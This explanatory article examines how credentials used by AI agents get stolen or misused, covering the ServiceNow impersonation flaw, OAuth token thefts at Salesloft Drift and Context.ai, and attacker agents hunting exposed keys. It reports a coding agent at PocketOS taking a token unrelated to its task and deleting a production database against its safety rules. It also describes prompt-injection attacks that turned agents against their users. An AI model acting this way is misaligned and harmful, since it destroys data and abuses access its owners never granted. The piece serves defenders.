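According to the official description, an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user is entitled to do. That includes a takeover, since administrators are entitled to create other administrators. ServiceNow classified the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the powerful agent better than the shared secret. The weakness catalogue has a separate category for secrets built into software, but the record does not use it.

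AppOmni lists these versions:

| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | 3.15.1 and earlier, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

MITRE's record starts the affected range for the agents at 5.0.26 instead of 5.0.24. The powerful agent came with the AI application, so the full attack threatened customers who had installed an affected version of that application. There were many of them, including nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 clients if all those who used both products had affected versions. Costello said, less precisely, that all ServiceNow customers were at risk because they all received the agent by default.

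Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the instances it hosts by replacing the connectors' secrets and removing the record management agent. ServiceNow emailed its customers the same day but kept its short advisory on a portal only they could open, The Stack reported. The public record appeared on 12 January 2026, two days before Costello planned to publish. ServiceNow told him the delay was meant to give customers who run the software on their own machines time to update it.

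AppOmni says that customers on ServiceNow's cloud need to do nothing. But according to the official record, some hosted customers with unusual configurations received an update separately, and everyone who has not yet applied the fix should do so. Anyone still running an old version is in more danger than in October 2025 because the details of the attack are now public.

ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, as CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reported. On 14 January 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the flaw's exploitation status as "none". Logs that can't identify an impostor make it harder to be sure. But outside agents had little legitimate reason to use the new connectors before December, so any traffic through them should have stood out to someone who looked.

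ServiceNow had another security problem in June 2026, when someone apparently used a flaw in one of its interfaces to reach customer data. *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes that incident, which is separate from BodySnatcher.

### What would have prevented it

With a separate secret for each customer, an attacker who learned one could have entered only that customer's instance. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten agents with one key. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking their secret, leaks expose an average of one company a year when the secrets are separate and 632 when all the companies share one.

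Even if each customer had had its own secret, anyone who obtained a company's secret could still have impersonated any of its employees by giving that employee's email address. Replacing the old secrets, as ServiceNow did, has the same limit. AppOmni says that ServiceNow rotated them, but not whether each customer now has a different one.

The impersonation would have failed if ServiceNow had required the connector to present a recent signed statement from the company's identity provider, issued for ServiceNow and naming the administrator. An attacker with only the secret and an email address could not have produced one. Employees could still have asked for a laptop in Slack, because the chat tool could have obtained the statement from a login they had already completed.

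According to Chen, ServiceNow's auto-linking already worked with signed tokens as well as fixed secrets. But if the connector signs the token with its own key, a thief who steals that key can again claim to be anyone. The protection is much stronger when the identity provider signs the token after checking the user.

AppOmni recommends requiring a second authentication factor when the platform links an outside user to an account, and says this would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. ServiceNow already supported this for any connector, but changing the setting alone gives no protection, because the script that performs the linking also has to carry out the check.

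ServiceNow's December release handles outside agents differently. An administrator creates an OAuth client or an API key in their company's own instance, according to a ServiceNow employee who posts as warren_chan. The API key belongs to an account that the administrator chooses, so a caller can no longer pick a user by email address. ServiceNow recommends giving that account only basic rights to run agents. But if several outside agents share a key, the logs will again show one service account for all of them.

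If the stock record management agent had been able to create only support tickets, Costello could have filed tickets in an administrator's name but could not have used the agent to create an administrator account. The agent inherited all the rights of the person it appeared to work for, and its tool added no useful limit. A safer design would allow an action only if both the user and the agent's task call for it.

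Limiting the agents' tools would have helped against other attacks too. CyberScoop describes earlier research by AppOmni in which an ordinary employee planted instructions in a data field. When an agent working for a user with more privileges read the field, it recruited other agents to change or reveal restricted records. A signed statement would not have stopped this, because everyone's identity was genuine, but the agents could not have done the damage without tools that could change or reveal those records.

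ServiceNow could remove its own agent from every instance, but customers can build equally powerful ones. Costello told TechInformed that every agent a company has, including those nobody uses, becomes a potential weapon when a flaw like this appears. AppOmni therefore advises companies to review new agents before deployment and switch off old ones. ServiceNow's own management tool flags agents unused for more than 90 days.

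## Tokens stolen from AI vendors at Salesloft Drift and Context.ai

ServiceNow put the same secret in every customer's system. AI vendors more often hold a separate token for each customer, which avoids that fault, but they keep all the tokens in one place. Thieves broke into Salesloft, which owns the sales chat agent Drift, in 2025, and into Context.ai, a start-up that offered an office assistant, in 2026. Both times, they copied customers' tokens and used them to enter the customers' accounts at other services.

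### What a customer approves

Suppose Maria's company puts a vendor's chat agent on its website. The agent answers visitors' questions and looks the visitors up in the customer database, so it needs database access when no employee is present. An administrator clicks "connect" in the vendor's settings. The database provider asks the administrator to log in, with a second factor if the company requires one, then lists what the vendor's software would be allowed to do, such as reading and adding contacts. If the administrator clicks "allow", the provider records an OAuth grant, which is a standing permission for the vendor to use the company's data within those limits.

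The provider gives the vendor two tokens instead of the administrator's password. The vendor sends the access token with each request, and it expires soon, often within an hour. The vendor then sends the refresh token to the provider to get a new access token. According to the developer guide *Refreshing Access Tokens*, the new token normally covers everything the old one did. Nobody has to log in or approve anything again, so the agent can still be working years after the administrator approved access. The grant ends when someone revokes it or when the refresh token expires, if it has an expiry date.

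*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) explains that refresh tokens let a service keep its access tokens short-lived and limited in scope, so that a leaked access token does less damage. But a refresh token carries the full access that the customer granted, so it is more valuable to a thief.

OAuth requires a vendor with its own servers to authenticate itself whenever it uses a refresh token. The vendor usually does this with a client secret, which is in effect a password for its application. It generally uses the same client secret for all its customers on a given service, so a thief who obtains the secret can pass this check for every customer whose refresh token they also have.

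A vendor with 2,000 customers who each connect three services holds 6,000 refresh tokens. The vendor can encrypt them, but its software has to decrypt them without human help whenever the agent runs, so an intruder with the same access as the software can read them too.

### The break-in at Salesloft

Drift chats with visitors on companies' websites and records what they want. The Record reported that companies typically connect it to Salesforce, the customer database provider.

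Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to find out how the intruders got in. Salesloft's security notices page, *Trust Center*, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. Between March and June the intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud, AWS, and took the tokens for customers' connections.

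Mandiant's final summary, current as of 30 September, adds that the intruders used GitHub personal access tokens, which let a program act for a developer, to look for more secrets. They copied some from environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs. One of those secrets may have given the intruders access to the AWS environment, but Salesloft has not said whether one did or how they got the GitHub tokens.

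CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, published before that summary, also criticized Salesloft for not explaining why it stored customers' tokens in the cloud environment. The storage is easier to explain than the break-in, because an agent that works unattended needs access to its tokens. Salesloft has published much less about how well it protected them there.

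### Ten days in August

The thieves had been inside Salesloft's systems for more than four months before anyone saw them use a customer's token. From 8 August until at least 18 August, a group that Google calls UNC6395 exported large amounts of data from the Salesforce systems of Drift's customers, according to Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

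Its queries show that the group first counted a company's customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then downloaded the details. Afterwards it searched the stolen data for credentials, including passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because people asking for help sometimes paste in a password or key. Long-term AWS keys are also easy to find because their identifiers begin with the same four letters.

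Google judged that the campaign's main purpose was to collect credentials. A working AWS key is more useful to a criminal than an address book because it may give access to a company's whole infrastructure. At the end of August, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in the cases it was investigating.

The figure of 700 victims comes from Austin Larsen of Google, who told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). His colleague Tyler McLellan said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the group access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The group then used a program to repeat the theft at one company after another.

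Salesforce said that the incident affected a "small number of customers". This may be consistent with Google's figure, since Salesforce has far more than 700 customers. Google counted organisations that the thieves could have reached, and nobody has published a count of those that lost data. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) gives "up to 700" as the total for a year of attacks through several vendors, which is hard to reconcile with Google's figure for Drift alone. It also attributes the Drift thefts to ShinyHunters, a known extortion group, whereas Google had not established who was behind them in August 2025.

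The stolen tokens were valid, so Salesforce treated the thieves' requests as Drift's. The thieves' requests and Drift's own appeared in the logs under the same account, the Drift connection user, and Google told customers to search for odd behaviour by that account. The thieves deleted the records of their export jobs, but this did not remove the underlying logs.

Investigators could tell the thieves' requests from Drift's by other traces. Some requests carried the label "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0", which the thieves' software had attached, though a more careful thief would have copied Drift's label. Of the 20 network addresses that Google listed, 18 belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from and that Drift had no reason to use.

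### Cutting the tokens off

Salesloft at first wrongly told customers that anyone who had not connected Drift to Salesforce was safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connects the agent to a company's mail, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

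Elastic, a software company that used Drift, received no warning that it was affected and began its own investigation after the news became public. It found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that the thieves might have had access to one mailbox through Drift Email.

Each service had to stop accepting Drift's tokens separately:

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What stopped working |
|---|---|---|
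| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | All of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| By 28 August | Google | Drift Email's tokens, and the connection between Drift and Google Workspace |
| By 5 September | Salesloft | All tokens issued under the client keys that Salesloft managed centrally |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Drift itself, which went offline until 16 September |

According to Google, the thefts from Salesforce stopped when the tokens stopped working. The email tokens stayed valid longer because Salesloft had underestimated the breach. Some customers had also connected Drift to other services with API keys. Salesloft could not revoke those keys, so the customers had to do it themselves at each service.

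Salesforce reconnected Salesloft's other products in early September. It kept Drift disabled until further notice, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

### Why the attempt on Okta failed

The login provider Okta also used Drift, and the thieves had a token for its Salesforce system. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the company searched its logs after hearing of the breach and found attempts to use the token. The attempts failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses, and these came from other addresses. Salesforce applied the rule to programs as well as people.

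Okta first had to route all its employees through a private network with fixed addresses so that the rule would not lock out anyone working from home. It would like to apply the same rule to all the outside software it uses, but many vendors do not support it.

Salesloft says all of Drift's genuine traffic comes from a published set of addresses. Any customer whose service offered the feature could therefore have written a similar rule for Drift. Okta sells security products, but its account is plausible because the addresses in its logs matched those Google had published.

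### From Context.ai to Vercel

The victims at Drift had chosen the vendor as companies. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, had never chosen Context.ai.

In June 2025, Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications through a connection that another company supplied. Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and chose "Allow All" when asked for permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to Vercel's Google Workspace.

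In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the forensics firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product. It first said on 19 April, after receiving information from Vercel and investigating further, that the intruder had also "likely compromised" the OAuth tokens of some of its consumer users.

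According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker used the access gained at Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there got into the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then moved through Vercel's internal systems and decrypted environment variables that customers had stored. Developers often use these for database passwords and API keys to other services.

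Vercel does not explain how the attacker went from controlling a Google account to controlling a Vercel account. A token with permission to read mail would have let the attacker collect login links or password resets, but neither company says this happened.

The attacker read variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading a variable back. Vercel first identified a limited subset of affected customers and later found a small number of other compromised accounts. It also warned that deleting a project would not protect customers, because a stolen database password works until someone changes it at the database.

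Vercel published its bulletin on 19 April 2026. That morning it released the identifier of the Google application involved so other companies could look for it, and by evening it had explained where the attack began. It estimated that the compromise of that application might affect hundreds of users across many organisations. It closed the incident on 16 October.

### What remains disputed

Neither company has published when the thief first used the Vercel employee's token. Context.ai says the tokens were stolen before it shut down its servers, and the thief must have used the employee's token by the time Vercel disclosed the breach. *Vercel Context.ai OAuth Breach 2026* (Choda, 2026) cites a Trend Micro report that a Vercel customer was warned on 10 April about a leaked OpenAI key. The key may have leaked elsewhere, but if it came from this breach, the attacker had customers' secrets at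 least nine days before Vercel told the public.

How the intruder got into Context.ai is also uncertain. Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks password-stealing malware, found that such malware had infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026 and stolen credentials, including some for Google Workspace. Hudson Rock thinks this probably led to the breach. *AI Autopsy* (Pages, 2026) presents the link as fact, but Context.ai has not confirmed it. The security company Trend Micro first wrote that the intrusion began around June 2024, then changed the date to about February 2026 in a later version of the same analysis.

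Someone using the ShinyHunters name asked $2 million for what they said was Vercel's data, including source code and 580 employee records. Choda reports that people linked to the group denied involvement and that a Google analyst suspected an impostor. Vercel has not confirmed the seller's claims. The company worked with GitHub, Microsoft and others to check the software packages it publishes, which many developers build into their products, and found no tampering.

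### A company's approval and an employee's

Drift's customers generally knew that they used Drift, so when the news broke, someone at each company could look up the connection and cancel it. Vercel's security staff may not have known that their company had a connection to Context.ai. Context.ai did not count Vercel as a customer, so a warning to its business customers in March would have missed Vercel.

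Vercel says the incident originated at Context.ai, while Context.ai points to the permissions that Vercel's settings allowed. Both accounts are correct but incomplete. The breach at Context.ai gave an attacker the token, and the broad permissions determined how much the attacker could do with it.

The stolen tokens also let the thieves in without logging in. Whoever approved the connection may have used a strong password and a hardware key, but the services did not require either again. They had issued the tokens in the ordinary way, and the victims' identity providers had no new login to check when the thieves used them. The login could be avoided at ServiceNow because of a flaw, whereas with Drift and Context.ai, OAuth worked as designed. People use OAuth because it allows access without a fresh login.

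In both cases the thieves also used the first set of credentials to look for more. They found keys in support cases using the Salesforce tokens, and reached customers' environment variables using the token at Vercel. Some people whose secrets they took had no dealings with the AI vendor, so a Vercel customer could have checked every application its own staff had approved and found nothing wrong.

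The thieves did not have to trick a language model in either case. AI matters here mainly because agents need broad and lasting access to be useful. Choda notes that AI office tools request wide permissions to read mail, files and calendars. An ordinary spreadsheet program has less need for access to a user's inbox.

Similar breaches have followed, including one at Klue, which collects information about its customers' competitors. On 12 June 2026, Klue noticed an intruder who had gained access to data in Salesforce and other sales systems. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) lists the security companies Huntress and Tanium among those affected, and *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports at least five affected security companies. Even companies that sell security can lose data this way, so customers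 probably can't prevent these breaches through better security staff alone.

API keys held by a vendor carry the same risk. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported a breach at OpenCode, which makes a coding agent. The breach may have exposed AI provider keys belonging to 1.4% of OpenCode Console users.

### Shorter lives for tokens

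An access token that expires in an hour offers little protection if the thief also has the refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens. The refresh token must also expire, after which someone has to approve the connection again.

If customers had to renew every grant after 90 days, with renewal dates spread evenly, about 11% (10 out of 90) of the tokens copied on 8 August would have expired by 18 August. The thief could have used the rest throughout the campaign. If grants lasted seven days, all the tokens would have expired by then, but an automated program can export a company's records on the first day. Administrators would also have to approve each connection 52 times a year, which encourages careless approvals.

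Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that refresh tokens expire after a period without use. This helps when an employee tries an AI tool once and forgets about it, but it would not have helped Drift's customers, whose agents were using their tokens every day. A thief who uses a stolen token also keeps it from expiring for inactivity.

Another technique, called rotation, replaces the refresh token at each renewal and cancels the old one. If a thief and the vendor both use copies of the same token, one of them will eventually present a cancelled token, and the service can then revoke the grant. Once Context.ai had shut down its product, however, a thief could have kept renewing a stolen token without triggering this check, with the vendor no longer using its copy.

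Shutting down the servers does not cancel the tokens, because Google decides whether to accept them. A vendor that closes a product after a break-in should revoke the grants or cancel its application's client secret, as Salesloft eventually did with its client keys. Context.ai's statement mentions closing the servers and associated resources but not revoking the tokens in March. Until the date of the attack on Vercel is public, outsiders cannot tell whether revoking the tokens then would have prevented it.

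*The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026) describes Vercel Connect, a product Vercel now sells that lets customers avoid storing long-lived tokens. A customer's agent proves its identity and receives a short-lived token for the task at hand. An intruder who copied the agent's environment variables would find no lasting credential for the connected service. However, Vercel renews the tokens automatically, so it presumably has to keep something that lets it do so. That moves the valuable credentials from many customers' projects to Vercel. This could be an improvement if Vercel guards them better than its customers would, but a serious breach at Vercel would again affect many companies at once.

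### Administrator approval

Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security told Pages that most Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 systems still let any employee connect an outside application to a work account. He recommends requiring an administrator's approval instead. This would probably have stopped the attack on Vercel at its first step, because an administrator would have had good reason to refuse an unfamiliar consumer product's request for full access to a work account.

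Requiring an administrator's approval would have made little difference to Drift's customers. They wanted a sales agent with access to their sales data, and an administrator reviewing the request in 2024 could not have known that someone would break into Salesloft's GitHub account the next year. The access may last for years after the administrator assesses the vendor.

Administrators can also review old grants. Blasco points out that employees try a tool, forget it and leave the company, but the grant remains active. Microsoft has responded to the thefts by improving Defender for Cloud Apps, which, according to SC Media, now analyses connected applications' permissions, gives each application a risk score and detects suspicious activity in close to real time.

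### Narrower permissions

The theft of Drift Email tokens shows how much a token's scope matters. Google found that the thieves could read only the mailboxes that a company had connected to Drift. At Elastic, this was a single email account. If Drift had asked for access to all mail at each company, the same theft would have exposed far more.

A chat agent that greets visitors may need to read contacts and record new leads in Salesforce, but it is less clear why it would need the text of old support cases. If a company had withheld those cases, the thieves would still have got its contact list, but fewer passwords and keys. Companies can also remove secrets from support cases, which helps regardless of who gets in.

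"Allow All" is at the other extreme. A token that could only create presentations in the Vercel employee's files would have been of little use for taking over the account. But narrow permissions make an agent less capable, so a vendor that requests them by default may lose customers to one that requests full access.

### Address restrictions

Okta's rule is the only one of these remedies known to have stopped the Drift thieves. It worked because they used the tokens from outside Drift's systems, mostly through Tor. The rule also has to be narrow, because one of the addresses on Google's list belonged to AWS, where Drift ran. A company that had allowed all of Amazon's addresses would have let requests from that address through.

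The thieves had also been inside Drift's AWS environment. If they had run their program there, its requests might have come from Drift's approved addresses, and Okta's rule would have allowed them. They may not have done so because so few customers had such a rule. If address restrictions become common, thieves will have more reason to work from inside the vendor, although that gives the vendor a better chance of noticing them.

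Companies can more easily restrict an approved vendor to known IP addresses than an AI tool that an employee has connected without telling anyone, because nobody has listed the addresses that tool should use. Clari, which has since combined with Salesloft, now publishes its IP addresses and urges customers to allow access only from them.

### Proof of possession, and its limits

Okta also recommends proof of possession and sells products that support it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines the standard those products use. Each request would need a signature, so a thief who found Drift's tokens in a log file or a misplaced backup could not use them.

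The Drift thieves had access to the environment where the agent ran, not just to a log file, and they also copied secrets from environment variables. A vendor's software needs its private key for every request, so a careless vendor would store the key near the tokens. An intruder who takes both can sign requests from any computer, and Salesforce would treat each signature as valid.

Refresh tokens are another weakness, because under the DPoP standard a service ties them to a signing key only if the application has no credentials of its own, as with a phone app. A vendor like Salesloft has a client secret, and the standard relies on that instead. A thief with both the refresh token and the client secret could therefore create a new key pair and request an access token tied to it, without needing the vendor's old signing key. To prevent this, the vendor also has to authenticate with a key that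 an intruder cannot copy, for example by signing a statement inside a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without releasing the key.

Even then, an intruder who controls the vendor's software can ask the module for signatures. Lodderstedt and colleagues claim only that such protection stops a thief from using the tokens while the thief cannot reach the module. That would still have helped Drift's customers, because the thieves could not have worked through Tor with the copied tokens alone and would have lost access to every customer when Salesloft shut them out. But Mandiant's dates for the intrusion cover the entire August campaign, so the thieves may have been able to reach the module throughout.

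## Keys left in files, and the agents that find them

The attackers who stole tokens from Salesloft and Context.ai had to break into those vendors first. Many keys are easier to reach because developers keep them in ordinary files on the computers where they run AI agents.

A coding agent on a laptop normally runs under the developer's own account, so it can open files that have nothing to do with its task. Some of those files probably contain keys. Many tools read a key from a configuration file when they start. Others take it from an environment variable, which a program normally passes to any program it launches. A log may hold a full copy of a request, including its key. Okta notes that putting a plain-text key in a configuration file or environment variable is a quick way to get an agent running, so people who experiment with agents probably leave more keys in plain text.

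### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent deleted that database on 24 April 2026.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It searched for a token that would let it do so, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single request. The deletion took nine seconds and removed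 the live production database that customers depended on.

The volume's backups seemed to have gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people came to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When Crane published this account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Crane announced the recovery in a post on 27 April, which Tom's Hardware quotes, and Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. PocketOS and its customers therefore suffered a few days of disruption, not the permanent loss of three months of records.

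Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the safety rules in its instructions. Crane calls this answer a confession, though a language model's explanation of an earlier action can be plausible and still be wrong about the cause. The main facts don't depend on the answer, because Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume.

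### What the token was for

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach PocketOS's services. But it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. Crane says that Railway didn't warn of this when it issued the token, and that every Railway token gives the same unlimited access.

Abdelwahab disputes the second claim. Railway also issues tokens for a single workspace or project, and can restrict a project token to one environment, such as staging. But Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

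The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, but not what its holder may do there. PocketOS presumably needed to manage domains for its live system, so even a token limited to the production environment could probably have been used to delete the production volume. A token that allowed only domain changes would have prevented the deletion. Crane asks for tokens to be limited by operation, as well as by environment and resource. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but it designed that option for outside applications that act for a user.

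Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, although its website already delayed deletion by 48 hours so that owners could change their minds. At least one customer ran into this before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, that customer reports deleting the wrong volume on 13 April, and an employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent.

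Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. The delay is a good remedy for mistakes because it applies no matter who makes the request. It doesn't protect against theft, because a thief who has copied a database still has the copy after the owner restores the original.

### Why Railway could not tell the agent from its owner

The agent's request consisted of the token, a delete instruction and the volume's identifier. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API handled it like a request from a developer's command-line tool or an automatic deployment script. The request did not identify the agent, its task or anyone who had approved the deletion. The token was a bearer token, so Railway could tell only that the caller had a copy.

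Proof of possession would have made little difference here, because the agent was on the owner's computer and could probably have signed requests with any private key the command-line tool could use.

A separate identity for the agent, with access only to staging, would have let Railway refuse the request, but only if the agent had no other credential. Railway has a connector for agents that uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent that uses the connector for its normal work can still pick up an old token from a file and call the API directly. By Abdelwahab's own account, the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's existing safeguards this way.

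No attacker was involved at PocketOS, but one who had steered the agent with prompt injection could have made it read the same file and use the token to send Railway the same request. The attacker could also have told the agent to send the token elsewhere for later use.

Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports a similar weakness in an automated version of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which could expose a project's secrets when it processed untrusted content on GitHub. Criminals have also used victims' own agents against them. Malware called s1ngularity made AI tools already installed on developers' computers search for secrets, according to Microsoft, and leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims.

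Microsoft has also described a group, Storm-3168, whose agent-driven attacks used compromised application identities and included deliberately deleting cloud resources.

### How many keys are in the open

The best-known count of leaked credentials comes from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding them. It searches the changes that developers publish on GitHub for credentials written directly into the code. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports 28.65 million for 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public repositories exposed more than 1.27 million credentials for AI services in 2025.

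GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of the changes that developers made with AI assistance, roughly twice the usual rate. The comparison can't show whether the AI tools caused the difference, because people who rely on them may have less experience or may be building software that needs more keys. The overall total also counts all exposed secrets, some of which will have expired or never given access to anything important.

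Experienced companies leak keys too. Comparitech's *65% of leading AI firms found leaking secrets on GitHub* summarises a study by the security company Wiz, which verified leaks at 65% of the leading AI companies it examined. Some of the keys were in deleted copies of projects or in employees' personal repositories, where a company may not think to look.

Companies also have exposed keys in their internal systems. Microsoft found more than 40,000 exposed credentials in the identity directories of 2,500 customer organisations, an average of 16 each. An identity directory lists the accounts that an identity provider uses. Intruders can often read much of it soon after getting in, so a password in one of its fields may give them access to the rest of the network.

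### What malware collects from ordinary computers

Nobody can survey the private files on people's laptops the way GitGuardian surveys public code. But criminals collect such files with infostealers, malware that copies passwords, keys and browser data. They sell the results as "logs" and give some away to attract subscribers. Okta studied one free batch, which appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026 and came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries.

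Okta searched the files for session tokens, which keep a user logged in to a website, and checked how many had not expired by the day of the release. Its results include these:

| Provider | Unique tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
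| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta's conclusion that most of the infected machines had AI-related tokens is true only if every Google login counts as one. Google uses one login for all its services, so many of the people with Google logins may never have used its AI products. Tokens for Anthropic, which mainly sells AI, were on 404 machines, or about 7%.

In a separate search, Okta looked for tokens in a common signed format and its encrypted variant. It found 555 signed tokens that were probably logins for AI services and 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. Okta reports that 1,843 of the tokens across both formats had not expired when the batch appeared. Some of these may still not have worked, because a user may have logged out or a provider may have cancelled the session. Okta does not report trying them, which would have meant entering strangers' accounts.

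The count of API keys is smaller but more certain. A scanning program found 24 that were still valid, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or about one for every 245 machines. A batch of developers' work computers would presumably contain more keys than this one, in which the only victim Okta describes caught the malware from a doctored copy of a video game. Okta adds that newer infostealers look specifically for AI keys and AI tools' configuration files.

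One stolen key can be very expensive. Okta cites an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in AI credits to a stolen API key, a software architect who got a surprise bill of $25,000, and another organisation that faced costs of nearly $1 million. Several AI providers let customers limit such losses by setting a spending cap for each key.

For browser sessions, Okta sees promise in Device Bound Session Credentials, a form of proof of possession that ties a session to one device. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support it, but each website must also add support. Once a site does, a session token copied from an infected machine should be useless elsewhere, though a static API key in a text file would remain as easy to steal as before.

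### Agents that search for keys

For years, ordinary programs have searched GitHub for keys. Attackers now use AI agents that can also work out what a key gives access to, then use the key.

In September 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that a group apparently seeking money had used several agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. The group first broke into one organisation's cloud systems and ran the campaign from there, so the traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) adds that the credentials belonged to third parties.

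Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used an agent framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. If an application works without a user, a thief needs only its client secret to get an access token. The attackers' agents used the secrets they found to act as those applications inside companies' systems.

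Jones (2026) reports in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* that, from 28 October, Microsoft's researchers saw sign-ins to several organisations from a single network address, using application secrets that still worked. In one case, the intruders stole data and further credentials, including some from Azure Key Vault, a service that companies use to keep secrets out of their code. The credentials in the vault were stored more safely, but an application whose own secret was exposed could still read them.

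The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. According to Reed's (2026) summary in *SecBlog Weekly 012*, various attackers had used the framework since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used it, including Salt Typhoon, which US officials link to China. Microsoft says the groups use it to speed up work they were already doing. Even so, a company that takes a day to cancel a leaked key may now act too late.

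Fast attacks can still fail. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an agent spent about two weeks in late October and early November trying to steal credentials for cloud and AI services from Perplexity, an AI search company. At one point it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity says that the agent got no secrets, customer data or access to internal services. It also says that its own agent product detected the attack first, a claim that helps promote the product. Related attacks on two other companies did obtain cloud credentials.

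The attacker wanted access to advanced AI models at someone else's expense, and the market for such access is growing. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, drawing on Google's report, says marketplace prices for credentials more than doubled in 2026. It also describes an intruder who used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful computers inside a victim's cloud account.

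### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files an agent can open and which network addresses it can contact. If the PocketOS agent could have opened only the files it needed, it would not have found the token. But the developer has to choose those files in advance, and a coding agent is useful partly because it can explore a project by itself. Crane does not say where the file containing the token was. If it was in the project folder, an agent with sandbox access to the whole folder could still have read the token.

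Network limits are a strong defence against an attacker who wants the agent to send a key to an unfamiliar server, but they might not have helped PocketOS. If the agent needed to contact Railway for its work on staging, a rule that allowed Railway's address would also have allowed the deletion, which went to the same service.

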